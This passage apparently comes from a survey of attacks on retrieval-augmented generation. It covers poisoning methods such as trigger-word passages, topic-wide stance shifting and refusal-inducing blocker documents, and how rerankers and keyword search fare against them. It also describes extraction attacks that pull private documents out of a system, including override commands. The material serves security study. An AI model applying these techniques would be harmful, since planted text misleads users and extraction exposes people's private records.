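The ranges cover the different generators used in each study and should not be read as a ranking of the attacks. The first version of CorruptRAG scored 89% to 97% on Natural Questions in its own paper but 47% to 58% in Lu and colleagues' tests, which used smaller models and a different retriever.

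ToxicRAG's figure for Natural Questions needs care because Lu and colleagues searched a small index instead of the full collection. The index held between 115 and 127 clean passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half of it was poison. Planted passages filled 47% of the retrieved places. The document planted for a given question can fill only one place in five, or 20%, so most of the other planted passages retrieved must have been written for other questions. The MS MARCO index, with 9,139 clean passages, was closer to a real collection, and the attack succeeded there 61% to 63% of the time.

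The same experiments suggest that a planted passage's content matters more than a high rank. On Natural Questions, a planted passage ranked first for 90% of questions under one-passage PoisonedRAG and 47% under ToxicRAG, yet PoisonedRAG succeeded on 30% to 46% of the questions, compared with 86% to 91% for ToxicRAG. Lu and colleagues caution that this is only an association, partly because they counted any planted passage, including those written for other questions.

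Most of these tests use isolated questions, but people often ask questions partway through a conversation. Chang and colleagues placed three rounds of related discussion before each target question and repeated their attack, AuthChain, on GPT-3.5. The attack's success rate fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 74% to 57% on Natural Questions. The researchers suggest that the earlier discussion may contain evidence for the right answer. If so, tests with isolated questions overstate the risk to conversational assistants.

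### Trigger words

An attacker who cannot predict a question may still be able to predict a word in it. In the *Phantom* attack (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024), the attacker plants a single passage that the system retrieves only when a question contains a chosen trigger, such as the name of a company or a person, whatever the rest of the question is about.

To achieve this, the attacker collects n unrelated questions, makes a second copy of each with the trigger t added, and searches for a passage p that minimises

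L = (1/n) Σ [sim(E(p), E(qⱼ)) − sim(E(p), E(qⱼ ⊕ t))]

The first term is the passage's similarity to a question without the trigger, and the second is its similarity to the same question with the trigger. If these average 0.3 and 0.8, for example, L is −0.5. A lower value means the trigger makes more difference to the passage's rank. Simply repeating the trigger many times never brought the passage into the top k.

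This is a practical version of the trigger-based poisoning that Arzanipour and colleagues define. The first term also makes the attack stealthy, because it penalises passages that are retrieved when the trigger is absent.

After a poisoned passage is retrieved, it still has to change the generator's output. Phantom's passage does this with a command and a string of text optimised to make the generator obey it, so the attack combines poisoning with indirect prompt injection. Chaudhari and colleagues used the attack to produce refusals, hostile opinions about the trigger, insults and threats, and copies of the retrieved passages. They tested it with three datasets, three retrievers, seven generators and thirteen triggers.

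The attacker no longer needs to know the question but does need the parameters of both the retriever and the generator for the optimisation. Chaudhari and colleagues relaxed this requirement by preparing passages on open models and transferring them to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They also attacked Chat with RTX, an Nvidia product that answers from the files on a user's computer, without knowing how its RAG system was built.

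BadRAG, an attack by Xue and colleagues, uses groups of related trigger words, because a single trigger misses anyone who uses a different word for the same thing. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who targets questions about US Republicans by collecting terms such as "Red States" and "Pro-Life". Like Phantom, BadRAG then optimises its passages to lie close to questions with those terms and far from questions without them.

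### A whole topic

PoisonedRAG and its single-document successors replace one short answer with another. This approach does not suit a question such as whether governments should regulate genetic testing, which has no single correct answer and which people ask in many forms. Topic-FlipRAG (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is designed to shift the system's answers on a whole topic for or against a position.

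The attacker starts with a document, d, that serves the chosen side, and a list Q of questions on the topic. A language model works out which points the questions have in common and adds the missing ones to the document by changing words, rewriting sentences and inserting short phrases. The edited document d′ should solve

maximise over d′: (1/|Q|) Σ sim(q, d′)

subject to three limits: the edits must stay small, d′ must remain similar in meaning to d, and it must still take the chosen side. In a second stage, the attacker uses a publicly available ranking model to generate a short piece of text that raises the document's rank further, and adds it to the document.

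This method does not require a false statement. The document could be somebody's sincere opinion that now ranks highly for every question on the topic and crowds out opposing views. Fact-checking would not reveal the problem, and Gong and colleagues argue that defences based on it are insufficient for questions of opinion.

The attack scored 0.5 across four subject areas on Gong and colleagues' measure of how far the answers' stance moved. They also had people use a poisoned system, and the participants' own views on the controversial topics shifted by more than 16%. The second result is more troubling, because a change in the answers' stance matters only if readers adopt it.

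The attack optimises the document for the questions on the attacker's list, so it should affect a new question only to the extent that the question resembles those. Although both papers call their setting black-box, Gong and colleagues give the attacker more access than PoisonedRAG does. Their attacker can question the target system and see which documents it used, while a black-box PoisonedRAG attacker never questions it.

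### Refusal instead of a false answer

An attacker may only want the system to stop answering. For example, a company might want an assistant to say nothing about a product recall. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) showed with several language models that a single planted "blocker" document can make a system refuse to answer a particular question.

An attacker who wants a RAG system to refuse a question does not have to invent a plausible falsehood. RAG systems often have instructions to refuse in some circumstances, and a blocker document exploits them. The system in Zou and colleagues' experiments, for instance, was instructed to say that it did not know if the passages did not contain the answer. Shafran and colleagues conclude that existing measures of a model's safety do not capture its resistance to this kind of jamming.

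In one of Shafran and colleagues' methods, the attacker only needs to be able to question the target system, and improves the blocker by trial and error. The method works, but the blockers it produces are easy to detect, and many real attackers could not ask enough questions to use it. Each blocker also works only for one question and its paraphrases. Shafran and colleagues leave open whether one document could jam a whole class of questions. Phantom comes close because it can cause a refusal whenever a question names a chosen brand, but its attacker starts with far more knowledge of the models.

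### Why generators accept false passages

The simplest reason a model follows a poisoned passage is that its designers tell it to use what it retrieves. Zou and colleagues, for example, instructed the model in their experiments to answer from the retrieved passages. Relying on the passages is also what makes RAG useful. A model that relied on its training instead would resist many of these attacks, but it would also ignore a hospital's new fasting protocol wherever it differed from the old one. A genuine update and a forged one can look the same from the text alone, which is why CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG present their falsehoods as updates.

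A passage is also more persuasive if it sounds authoritative. Chang and colleagues took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without any documents. They replaced the right answer with a wrong one in genuine documents, then made a second set of the false documents with institutional backing and recent dates. The table shows how often each model gave the wrong answer with the plain false documents and with the authoritative ones.

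| Correct documents in the mix | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 37.6% → 71.7% | 41.1% → 55.4% | 17.9% → 55.5% |
| Two-thirds | 14.5% → 52.1% | 16.2% → 40.2% | 7.6% → 43.5% |
| Three-quarters | 7.6% → 47.0% | 16.8% → 42.9% | 2.5% → 46.1% |

When correct documents outnumbered false ones three to one, GPT-4o almost never accepted the plain falsehood but accepted the authoritative version nearly half the time. The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of authority, because the attack also tailors the added text to the question. Lu and colleagues varied the number of authorities that ToxicRAG requested between 5 and 25 and found little difference, so requesting more authorities does not seem to make the attack more effective.

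Clear structure also makes a document more likely to influence the answer, whether the document is true or false. Chang and colleagues rewrote correct documents as complete chains of evidence and mixed them with false ones. When three-quarters of the documents were false, the rewriting raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 79.7% to 88.2%. The generator appears to rely most on the passage that best fits the question, whether or not an attacker wrote it.

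Planted passages that repeat the same answer can look like agreement between independent sources, because the generator has no information about who wrote them unless the system also passes on their provenance. Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five retrieved passages were planted, and the attack's success rate on Natural Questions rose from 48% with one planted passage to 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. But each planted passage also replaced a clean one, so these figures combine the effect of repetition with the loss of contradicting evidence.

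Zhang and colleagues' count of supporting passages helps to explain how one false passage can succeed 48% of the time against four clean ones. If only one or two of the clean passages contain the right answer, the false one competes with those rather than with all four.

The attack is less likely to succeed when the planted text contradicts what the model learned in training. *SilentRetrieval* (2026), which describes another poisoning attack, reports that about 18% of the attack's failures at the generator occurred because models kept to their own knowledge of well-established constants, such as the speed of light. In one of PoisonedRAG's failures, the planted passage stated that the acetate ion was now called "sulfate ion", but GPT-3.5 still answered "acetate ion".

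This protection should be weakest for the information that organisations most want from RAG. The speed of light may appear thousands of times in a model's training data, but a supplier's current prices and a bank's internal rules are absent from it. If a forged document gives the wrong figure, the model can check it only against the other retrieved passages.

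## Do poisoning attacks work on realistic systems?

Most reported success rates come from simple systems in which the retriever passes its top few passages straight to the generator and the attacker knows what the user will ask. Deployed systems often add a reranker, combine embeddings with keyword search, or let the model search several times. Any of these can keep a planted passage out of the answer, at least until attackers adapt.

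### What a reranker stops

*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing attacks with and without a reranker, using 500 questions from Natural Questions and planting five documents for each question. The retriever selected 100 candidates, and a small reranker chose the five that reached the generator, Llama3-8B. The researchers had tuned the reranker on 1,000 other questions using only genuine documents. They then wrote two new attacks, shown in the last two rows of the table.

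| Attack success rate | No reranker | MiniLM reranker | ELECTRA reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the model | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| CorruptRAG, first version | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten as prose | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| False statements without a copied question | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |
| New black-box attack | 91.8% | 63.0% | 66.8% |
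| New white-box attack | 82.2% | 72.2% | 71.0% |

A reranker helps because it processes the question and the passage together. Copying the question into a passage is enough to bring their embeddings close, but a reranker can relate each word of the question to each word of the passage, so it tends to give a low score to a copied question followed by a command or an awkward template. It also learns to score such passages low because its negative training examples were passages that the retriever had found similar to the question but that did not help answer it.

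Yang and colleagues introduced a reranker and also added the target question to every candidate passage before reranking, so poisoned passages no longer gained an advantage by copying it. A reranker without this step might protect less.

In the table, the reranker also appears to penalise odd text much more than false text. Commands to the model lost 65 points with MiniLM, whereas plain false statements lost only 9. A reranker is trained to score fluent, direct answers highly, whether or not they are true.

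That is why the protection did not last. For the new black-box attack, Yang and colleagues had a language model write an encyclopaedia-style paragraph that opens with the false answer, adds supporting detail and stays on the subject. The white-box attack then uses the reranker's parameters to choose a few character changes, about 1% of the text, that raise the passage's score. With one planted document per question, it succeeded on 58.6% of Natural Questions questions and 31.6% of MS MARCO questions.

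The character changes seem to help only an attacker who knows which reranker the system uses. Yang and colleagues describe the white-box attack as transferring well between rerankers, but their figures show little gain over the black-box version. On MS MARCO, passages optimised for ELECTRA succeeded 39.4% of the time against MiniLM, compared with 40.6% for the black-box attack. Passages optimised for MiniLM succeeded 51.4% of the time against ELECTRA, compared with 51.2%. Nearly all of the attack's success in these tests came from the well-written paragraph, which anyone can write.

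The study has several limits. Its main tests used generators with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Under the black-box attack, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave the attacker's answer 67.8% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter version gave it 46.8% of the time. The attacker also knew every question in advance.

The systems were also not very accurate even without an attack. Llama3-8B answered 37.4% of the questions correctly with MiniLM and 41.4% with ELECTRA. With MiniLM, the black-box attack had a success rate of 63.0% but cut accuracy by only 21.6 points, to 15.8%, so many of its successes must have replaced answers that were already wrong or missing. The success rate therefore overstates how many correct answers the attack destroyed, although replacing "I don't know" with a confident falsehood can still do harm.

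### Keyword search

Many systems combine embeddings with a keyword index. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested whether this stops an attack that plants two documents, one mostly innocent and one containing harmful instructions, and needs the system to retrieve both. The collection held 67,941 posts from a computer security forum. The combined score for a passage d and a question q was

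score(q, d) = α · v(q, d) + (1 − α) · b(q, d)

where v is the embedding similarity and b the keyword score, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With embeddings alone (α = 1), both documents reached the top five in 38% of 50 attacks. With α at 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3, none of the attacks managed it. The attacker had optimised the text for its embedding, which did not give it the right keywords.

When the attacker optimised for both scores, the system retrieved both documents in all 25 trials. Thornton counted an attack as successful only if the documents also stayed hidden when users asked harmless questions, so the reported success rates were 20% to 44%. By that stricter standard, the original attack on embeddings alone had a success rate of 6% rather than 38%. The adapted attack therefore succeeded more often against the combined system than the original did against embeddings alone, although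 it had fewer documents to compete with because it was tested on a sample of just 2,000.

Thornton recommends giving keywords at least half of the weight, but the adapted attack succeeded more often at those settings (36% and 44%) than when embeddings had 70% of the weight (20%).

Keyword search should also offer little protection against a passage that opens with the user's question, since the passage then contains the question's keywords. When Yang and colleagues replaced their embedding-based retriever with BM25 keyword search, their black-box attack still succeeded on 40.8% of the questions from Natural Questions.

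### Correct documents and rival attackers

A planted passage has to compete with the other texts in the knowledge base. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAG Security Bench, which compares 13 attacks and 7 defences under the same conditions. It also tests the attacks on two larger versions of each dataset, made by adding texts that contain the correct answers.

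Black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded 62% of the time on the original version of Natural Questions, 11% on the medium version and 3% on the large one. The rewritten version of CorruptRAG declined less steeply, from 88% to 50% and then 20%, and it succeeded 44% of the time on the large version of MS MARCO. To explain the drop, the researchers counted the correct texts among the top five. Most questions in the original Natural Questions had only one, while those in the larger versions had more. The researchers used a language model, rather than a string search, to judge the answers.

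Whether a real system gets this protection depends on how many genuine pages answer the question. Thousands of web pages may give the date of a famous battle, but a hospital may state its fasting rule in a single protocol. A forged page about fasting would compete with only that protocol, just as it would face only one genuine page for most questions in the original Natural Questions dataset.

Attackers may also have to compete with each other. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PoisonArena, where two to seven attackers push different false answers to the same question. Black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded 73.8% of the time alone, but only 7.6% of the time against rivals. The success rate of GASLITE, which optimises its text for a whole concept, fell less, from 87.2% to 57.7%.

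To rank the attacks, Chen and colleagues gave each a strength θ, estimated from many simulated contests. The probability that attack i beats attack j is then

P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

GASLITE's strength was 1.69 and black-box PoisonedRAG's was −0.23, which gives GASLITE an 87% chance of beating PoisonedRAG when the two compete. An attack's success rate when used alone poorly predicted its ranking against other attacks. For example, AdvDecoding succeeded 49.0% of the time alone, well below PoisonedRAG, but consistently beat PoisonedRAG when they competed directly.

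Competition makes each attacker less likely to win, but it does not make the user safer, because the user may receive a different attacker's falsehood. Such competition is also plausible only where several parties care about the answer, as with product recommendations or elections, and few people would compete to falsify a hospital's fasting rule.

### Do stronger models resist false passages?

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. They planted one document per question and tested eight models on 100 questions from each of three datasets, keeping only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. In their own attack, the planted document names the correct answer, calls it a common misconception and explains how the supposed mistake arose. The table gives success rates for five of the models, averaged over the three datasets.

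| Attack | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, one passage | 67% | 34% | 54% | 41% | 43% |
| AuthChain (false authority) | 85% | 52% | 63% | 38% | 44% |
| Direct injection | 49% | 45% | 94% | 55% | 37% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten (false update) | 77% | 46% | 84% | 79% | 52% |
| DenialRAG (false correction) | 90% | 52% | 69% | 40% | 52% |

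On average, all five attacks succeeded less often against the four models that Zhurekbay and colleagues class as frontier models (the last four in the table) than against four smaller or cheaper ones. The difference in success rate ranged from 12 percentage points for CorruptRAG to 30 for DenialRAG. But GPT-5.2 was more vulnerable to every attack than the older GPT-4o, and GPT-5.5 still gave CorruptRAG's false answer on 69% to 91% of the questions, depending on the dataset.

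Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that the type of false claim explains the difference. If a passage says that a well-known fact was always wrong, a strong model can compare the claim with what it learned in training, but it can't use its training to check a claim that the fact has changed.

The scoring may exaggerate these figures. An attack counted as successful if the model's response contained the attacker's answer anywhere, so a model that reported the supposed update and then rejected it would count as fooled. Stronger models may give such responses more often. *GuardRAG* (2026), a defence paper that includes tests of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, uses the same kind of scoring.

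Two other comparisons are less informative. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that a Claude model was the most resistant of ten, but they ran their tests in early 2025. Thornton gave poisoned documents directly to five models in 15 scenarios and counted how often the output contained usable attack instructions. GPT-5.3 failed in 7 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 9 and Llama 4 in 14. However, another model that rated the answers for harm found violations in 5 of GPT-5.3's and only 1 of Claude's. The test does not show which of those two is safer, because it has so few scenarios and the ranking changes with the measure.

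There is still no good test of the best models in a realistic system, because none of these studies combines a frontier model with a reranker and questions that the attacker had to guess.

Evidence on long contexts is also limited. Zhurekbay and colleagues gave two small models between 1 and 20 passages. The DenialRAG attack succeeded between 83% and 93% of the time, and adding clean passages did not clearly reduce its success rate. But 20 short passages are far less text than many current models can process at once, and the test guaranteed that the planted passage would be among them.

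### Agents that search repeatedly

An agent that can search again has a chance to check a suspicious claim. Bi, Wang and colleagues (*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, 2026) tested this with shopping questions and invented brands. They mixed 770 poisoned pages into 72,039 real ones and presented the same false claim three ways: as a bare assertion, inside a natural-looking guide or review, and with fake certificates, ratings and user reports.

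The ten agents in the test were less likely to recommend a fake brand when they could search and open pages than when they received all the material at once. They were no better at recognising false evidence, though, and recognised it less often as the fake support became more elaborate. A prompt urging caution made the agents check more claims, but those that had already accepted a fake brand rarely dropped it after checking. Bi and colleagues conclude that the agents' weak point is acting on contrary evidence once they have found it.

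Repeated search can also make poisoning worse, because the first documents a research agent finds influence what it looks for next. *FORGE* (2026) describes how one early false document can redirect the research plan and bring in more poisoned documents later. However, Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that a system that retrieves only when it needs to is much harder to poison, because the planted text often never reaches the model.

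Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that an agent's searches often return the same few pages, so running dozens of varied searches dilutes any single page less than one might expect. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source research agents. Between 17% and 23% of the retrieved addresses led to sites where users write the content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, and some pages came up for many different questions.

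The researchers then simulated adding as few as 13 words to one of these pages. The altered text reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs. When it did, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the product or business that the attacker was promoting. Multiplying the ends of these ranges suggests that roughly 22% to 39% of all runs produced such a report. This is lower than many laboratory rates, but the attacker did not know the users' questions, the agent's searches or the models involved.

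In a separate test with 460 questions about dietary supplements, changing one page led the agents to recommend a fake compound 10% of the time. The researchers altered search results before they reached the agents instead of changing the live web, so they could not run the full attack on commercial products. However, they found that 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports led to user-written pages.

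### How attackers get write access

Most poisoning studies start with the poisoned documents already in the knowledge base. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov object that this is often unrealistic for private or carefully managed collections. How hard it is to insert a document depends on the route the attacker uses.

Attackers can plant false text on public wikis and forums, since anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles or comment on a Reddit thread. If they add it to a popular page, they don't have to get the page ranked, because search engines already return it. Moderators may remove the false text, but a system that copied the page before its removal will keep the false version until it refreshes its copy.

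**Crawled web pages.** An attacker can easily publish a new page, but it is hard to get a search engine to return it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov point out that businesses spend more than $80 billion a year trying to rank higher in search results. If a system crawls only a fixed list of sites, the attacker has to get text onto one of them.

**Customer uploads.** A support ticket or uploaded form may enter the index automatically. If the system keeps each customer's documents separate, a customer can mislead only the assistant that answers them or the staff member who handles their case. If all tickets share one index, a single false ticket could affect answers to everyone, since some poisoning attacks need only one document.

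An employee who can edit an internal wiki has the access that the laboratory attacks require, can probably guess how colleagues word their questions, and can test the attack on the live assistant. The main deterrent is that edits made under a named account are easy to trace.

An attacker who can add documents to a collection may still be unable to get them retrieved. Thornton also tested a collection of 156,777 documents from a network security company. Planted texts written for a different collection never appeared in the results, but texts optimised with the company's own embedding model ranked first or second in all three scenarios. Three scenarios are too few to estimate a reliable success rate, but the results suggest that an attacker gains a lot from knowing which embedding model a system uses.

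### Is the threat overstated or understated?

The chance that an attack causes a false answer is a product of three probabilities:

P(false answer) = P(planted) × P(retrieved, if planted) × P(accepted, if retrieved)

Laboratory tests normally assume that the attacker's document is already in the index, and they tell the attacker the question, which makes the attack more likely to succeed. If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting a document into the index, a 60% laboratory success rate becomes 6%. This is the best argument that the published figures overstate the threat, and it is strongest for a collection that few people can edit.

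The results of some attacks have also proved hard to reproduce. In RAG Security Bench, Phantom never made the system refuse a question on any dataset, and BadRAG succeeded at most 35% of the time. Zhang, Xin and colleagues report that they reproduced both methods faithfully. Their default generator was GPT-4o-mini, whose parameters are secret, and Phantom relies on text optimised to make a generator obey a command. Phantom's failure may therefore reflect how poorly such text transfers between models more than any problem with the original experiments.

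Other benchmarks cover parts of the problem. According to Xu and colleagues, SafeRAG tests noisy, conflicting, toxic and refusal-inducing text at each stage of the RAG process, while Rag 'n Roll tests indirect prompt injection in complete applications.

Tests that reuse old poisoning attacks can understate the threat, because attackers adapt. A low success rate against a new obstacle often means that nobody has yet written an attack for it. When Yang and colleagues added a reranker, the success rate of CorruptRAG's first version fell to 3.0%, but changing about 5% of the attack text's characters brought it back up to 42.4%.

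An attacker does not need a high success rate, because commenting on a forum costs almost nothing and one altered page can affect every user who asks about the topic. For a fraudster promoting a fake supplement, getting it into 10% of reports may be enough. Most tests also check for only one exact false answer, so they miss answers that are slanted or incomplete.

The argument that laboratory success rates understate the risk is most convincing for agents that read the open web. P(planted) can be close to 1 there for anyone with a forum account, and the experiments by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov already account for questions that the attacker has not seen. For a well-guarded internal collection, the laboratory rates are better read as the success rates to expect once an attacker has got a document in.

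## How do private documents leak?

An attacker can often steal text from a knowledge base just by asking questions that make the system include more of the retrieved text in its answer. Other attacks require no questions, such as copying the vector database and turning its embeddings back into text.

### Getting the system to repeat its passages

The early attacks used the two-part questions described earlier, which Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, wrote as

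q = information + command

The attacker uses the command to request the retrieved text and chooses the information based on what they want to extract. The information could be the name of a disease, words that usually come before a phone number, or random text from the web if the attacker has no specific target.

Zeng and colleagues tried to extract text from 500,000 emails from Enron, the collapsed US energy company, and from 200,000 online conversations between doctors and patients. The system retrieved two documents per question. They asked 250 random questions for each collection, and GPT-3.5 copied at least 20 tokens from the stored text in 116 answers for the emails and 115 for the medical conversations. With 250 questions that named particular diseases, they extracted 148 relevant medical conversations.

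A more forceful command, which told the model to ignore its previous instructions, was less effective. It was longer, so it took up more of each question. This probably made the questions' embeddings too similar, and the retriever returned fewer distinct documents.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, ran a similar attack on ten open models. The knowledge base held 1,165 recent Wikipedia articles, chosen because the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The researchers compared the answers with the retrieved text using ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order, here on a scale of 0 to 100. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 80, and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 90. The attack exploits a model's ability to follow instructions, which also makes it useful as an assistant. In a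 separate comparison of four models, training them to follow instructions raised the score by 66 points on average.

The same team then attacked 25 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people have built around their own files. All 25 revealed stored text, 17 after one question and the rest after two. In two longer attacks, 100 questions recovered 41.7% of a 77,000-word novel and 3.2% of a 1,569,000-word Wikipedia collection. The Wikipedia attack recovered more text, about 50,000 words compared with about 32,000 from the novel. The novel was the first Harry Potter book, so the model may have produced some of it from its training data rather than from the stored file.

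### Stealing with ordinary questions

A filter can easily recognise a request to repeat documents. The attack that Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Leaks*, call IKEA avoids such requests and collects facts from normal answers:

1. The attacker starts with the assistant's general subject, which is usually public, and has a language model list related concepts.
2. The model turns a concept into a natural question, such as how doctors diagnose genetic disorders, and the attacker saves the answer.
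3. If the system refuses or gives an unrelated answer, the attacker becomes less likely to choose similar concepts.
4. If the answer is useful, the attacker looks for a new concept nearby.

For the last step, let q be the question just asked and y the answer. The new concept w is the one that solves

minimise over w: sim(w, q), subject to sim(w, y) ≥ γ · sim(q, y)

The condition keeps the attacker close to the material just found, while the minimisation moves the attacker away from the question already asked. The constant γ is between 0 and 1, and a lower value allows a larger step.

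*Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced RAGCrawler, which also asks ordinary questions but plans them using all the answers it has received so far. It extracts facts from each answer and adds them to a graph of things and the relations between them. Suppose a software company's support assistant has revealed the fixes for a login fault and a replication fault. If the graph also contains a storage fault with no fix, RAGCrawler asks about the storage fault next.

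The attacker wants to choose B questions that maximise coverage, the share of the collection that the system retrieves at least once:

coverage = |R(q₁, D) ∪ … ∪ R(q_B, D)| / |D|

Yao and colleagues prove that always choosing the question expected to add the most coverage achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected coverage of the best possible strategy. This does not guarantee that an attacker will reach 63% of the collection. A real attacker cannot see which documents the system retrieved, so RAGCrawler estimates the added coverage from how much its graph grows, and the proof does not fully apply to it.

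Yao and colleagues tested the attacks on samples of 1,000 documents from four collections, with ten documents retrieved per question. The table shows the results with Llama 3.1 8B as the generator.

| Collection | IKEA's coverage, 1,000 questions | RAGCrawler's coverage, 1,000 questions | Questions RAGCrawler needed for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID (biomedical papers) | 16% | 49% | 4,040 |
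| SciDocs (scientific papers) | 51% | 66% | 1,163 |
| NFCorpus (consumer health) | 50% | 80% | 595 |
| Healthcare (patient questions and answers) | 69% | 81% | 568 |

Across all four generators, RAGCrawler averaged 66.8% and IKEA 46.1%. RAGCrawler's own language model cost the attacker $0.33 to $0.53 per collection, excluding any fees for using the target system. A detector based on a language model flagged only 1.07% of RAGCrawler's questions as suspicious.

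The size of the samples matters a great deal. If the system retrieves k documents per question, then

coverage ≤ B × k / |D|

With 1,000 questions and ten documents retrieved per question, the system could retrieve each of its 1,000 documents ten times. The full TREC-COVID collection has about 171,300 documents, so the same number of questions could cover at most 5.8% of it. The published percentages are therefore most relevant to small collections, such as a clinic's protocols or the support notes for one product. An attacker targeting a bank's full archive would need to ask far more questions or concentrate on one subject.

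*SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these attacks, needs no language model of its own. It replaces some of the tokens in a passage it has already recovered, to move the text's embedding away from that passage and from the other questions made from it. It then sends the altered text as the next question, with a command to reveal the retrieved passages. Within a fixed number of questions, SNAPRAG recovered up to 96.9% of a collection. To recover half, it needed as few as about one-seventh of the questions that existing attacks needed. Unlike IKEA, it relies on a command that a filter might catch. But when tested on five systems that checked both questions and answers, it was the leading attack on four, and it recovered between 50.7% and 96.3% from at least those four.

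### What the percentages measure

A single attack can produce very different percentages, depending on what is counted. Suppose an attacker asks 200 questions of a system with 10,000 passages, and the system retrieves five for each question. Those 1,000 retrievals include repeats and cover only 600 different passages. The text of 300 appears in the answers, which is 3% of all the passages in the system but 50% of the different passages retrieved. The attacker gets some useful information from 180 of the questions, or 90%.

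| What the study reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that produced useful information | 180 ÷ 200 | 90% |
| Different passages, as a share of all retrievals | 600 ÷ 1,000 | 60% |
| Passages repeated in answers, as a share of all retrievals | 300 ÷ 1,000 | 30% |
| Share of the collection retrieved (coverage) | 600 ÷ 10,000 | 6% |
| Share of the collection recovered as text | 300 ÷ 10,000 | 3% |

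The first three measures correspond to ones in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic comparison so far. Yao and colleagues report the fourth. The fifth resembles the measure used for the Harry Potter result, except that Qi, Zhang and colleagues compared lengths of text rather than numbers of passages.

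Published figures for IKEA differ widely. Its own paper reports extracting more than 91% of text chunks, Yao and colleagues found 46.1% coverage, and the benchmark gives 24.5%. The 91% is probably a share of the passages retrieved, while the benchmark's figure is a share of the whole collection. The two studies also used different systems; Wang and colleagues, for example, included a reranker. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems via Knowledge Asymmetry Exploitation* (2025) tries to identify which sentences in an answer came from private documents. It reports a "privacy extraction rate" of over 91% for systems that cover a single field, but this measures something else and cannot be ranked against IKEA's 91%.

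The benchmark removes some of these differences by running six attacks on the same systems. The table shows the benchmark's second type of measure, distinct passages as a share of all retrievals, averaged over four collections.

| How the attack chooses its questions | Original attack | Questions also kept unlike earlier ones | Original attack, with weak matches filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 11.7% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
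| Random tokens | 20.3% | 25.1% | 11.2% |
| IKEA: natural questions about related concepts | 24.5% | 35.5% | 31.3% |
| CopyBreak: new topics and continuations of recovered text | 26.5% | 27.7% | 22.4% |
| Random embeddings typical of English sentences | 56.9% | 71.8% | 28.7% |
| DGEA: embeddings far from recovered passages | 60.9% | 67.2% | 24.0% |

DGEA ranked first in the original test, but the random-embedding attack overtook it once the questions also had to differ from one another. DGEA also became much less effective when the attacker's embedding model differed from the target's. When a defence filtered out weak matches, IKEA ranked first and its score rose from 24.5% to 31.3%. The score may have risen only because the filter reduced the total number of retrievals, not because more information leaked.

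The table covers only retrieval, and a retrieved passage may never reach the attacker. On a collection of Chinese medical conversations, the random-token attack scored 60.7 out of 100 on the benchmark's measure of copied wording, while IKEA scored 0.2. That difference matters to a publisher worried about copying, but less to a patient, because a paraphrase can still reveal a diagnosis. Coverage and copied wording also don't measure how useful the stolen material is. When Yao and colleagues built substitute assistants from stolen answers about scientific papers, the one built with IKEA answered only 1.8% of test questions, though IKEA had covered 51% of the collection. The one built with RAGCrawler, which had covered 66%, answered 38%.

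The evidence on how readily newer models repeat passages is mixed. Qi, Sahu and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini repeated more text on command than two small open models. In Yao and colleagues' tests, RAGThief, an older attack that uses explicit commands, extracted nothing from GPT-4o-mini. The two studies used differently worded commands, which may explain the conflict. In the benchmark, a plain request to repeat the text worked better than one that first told the model to ignore its instructions, because that instruction often triggered the model's safety training.

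### Finding out whether a document is in the collection

A man with a copy of his sister's discharge letter could use membership inference to find out whether the hospital's assistant holds it. In a mask-based attack, he removes a few details from the letter, such as a drug, its dose and the date of admission, and asks the assistant to fill in the gaps. If the letter is in the knowledge base, the retriever should find it from the remaining words, and the generator can copy the missing details from it. Otherwise, the generator has to guess, so correct answers suggest that the assistant holds the letter.

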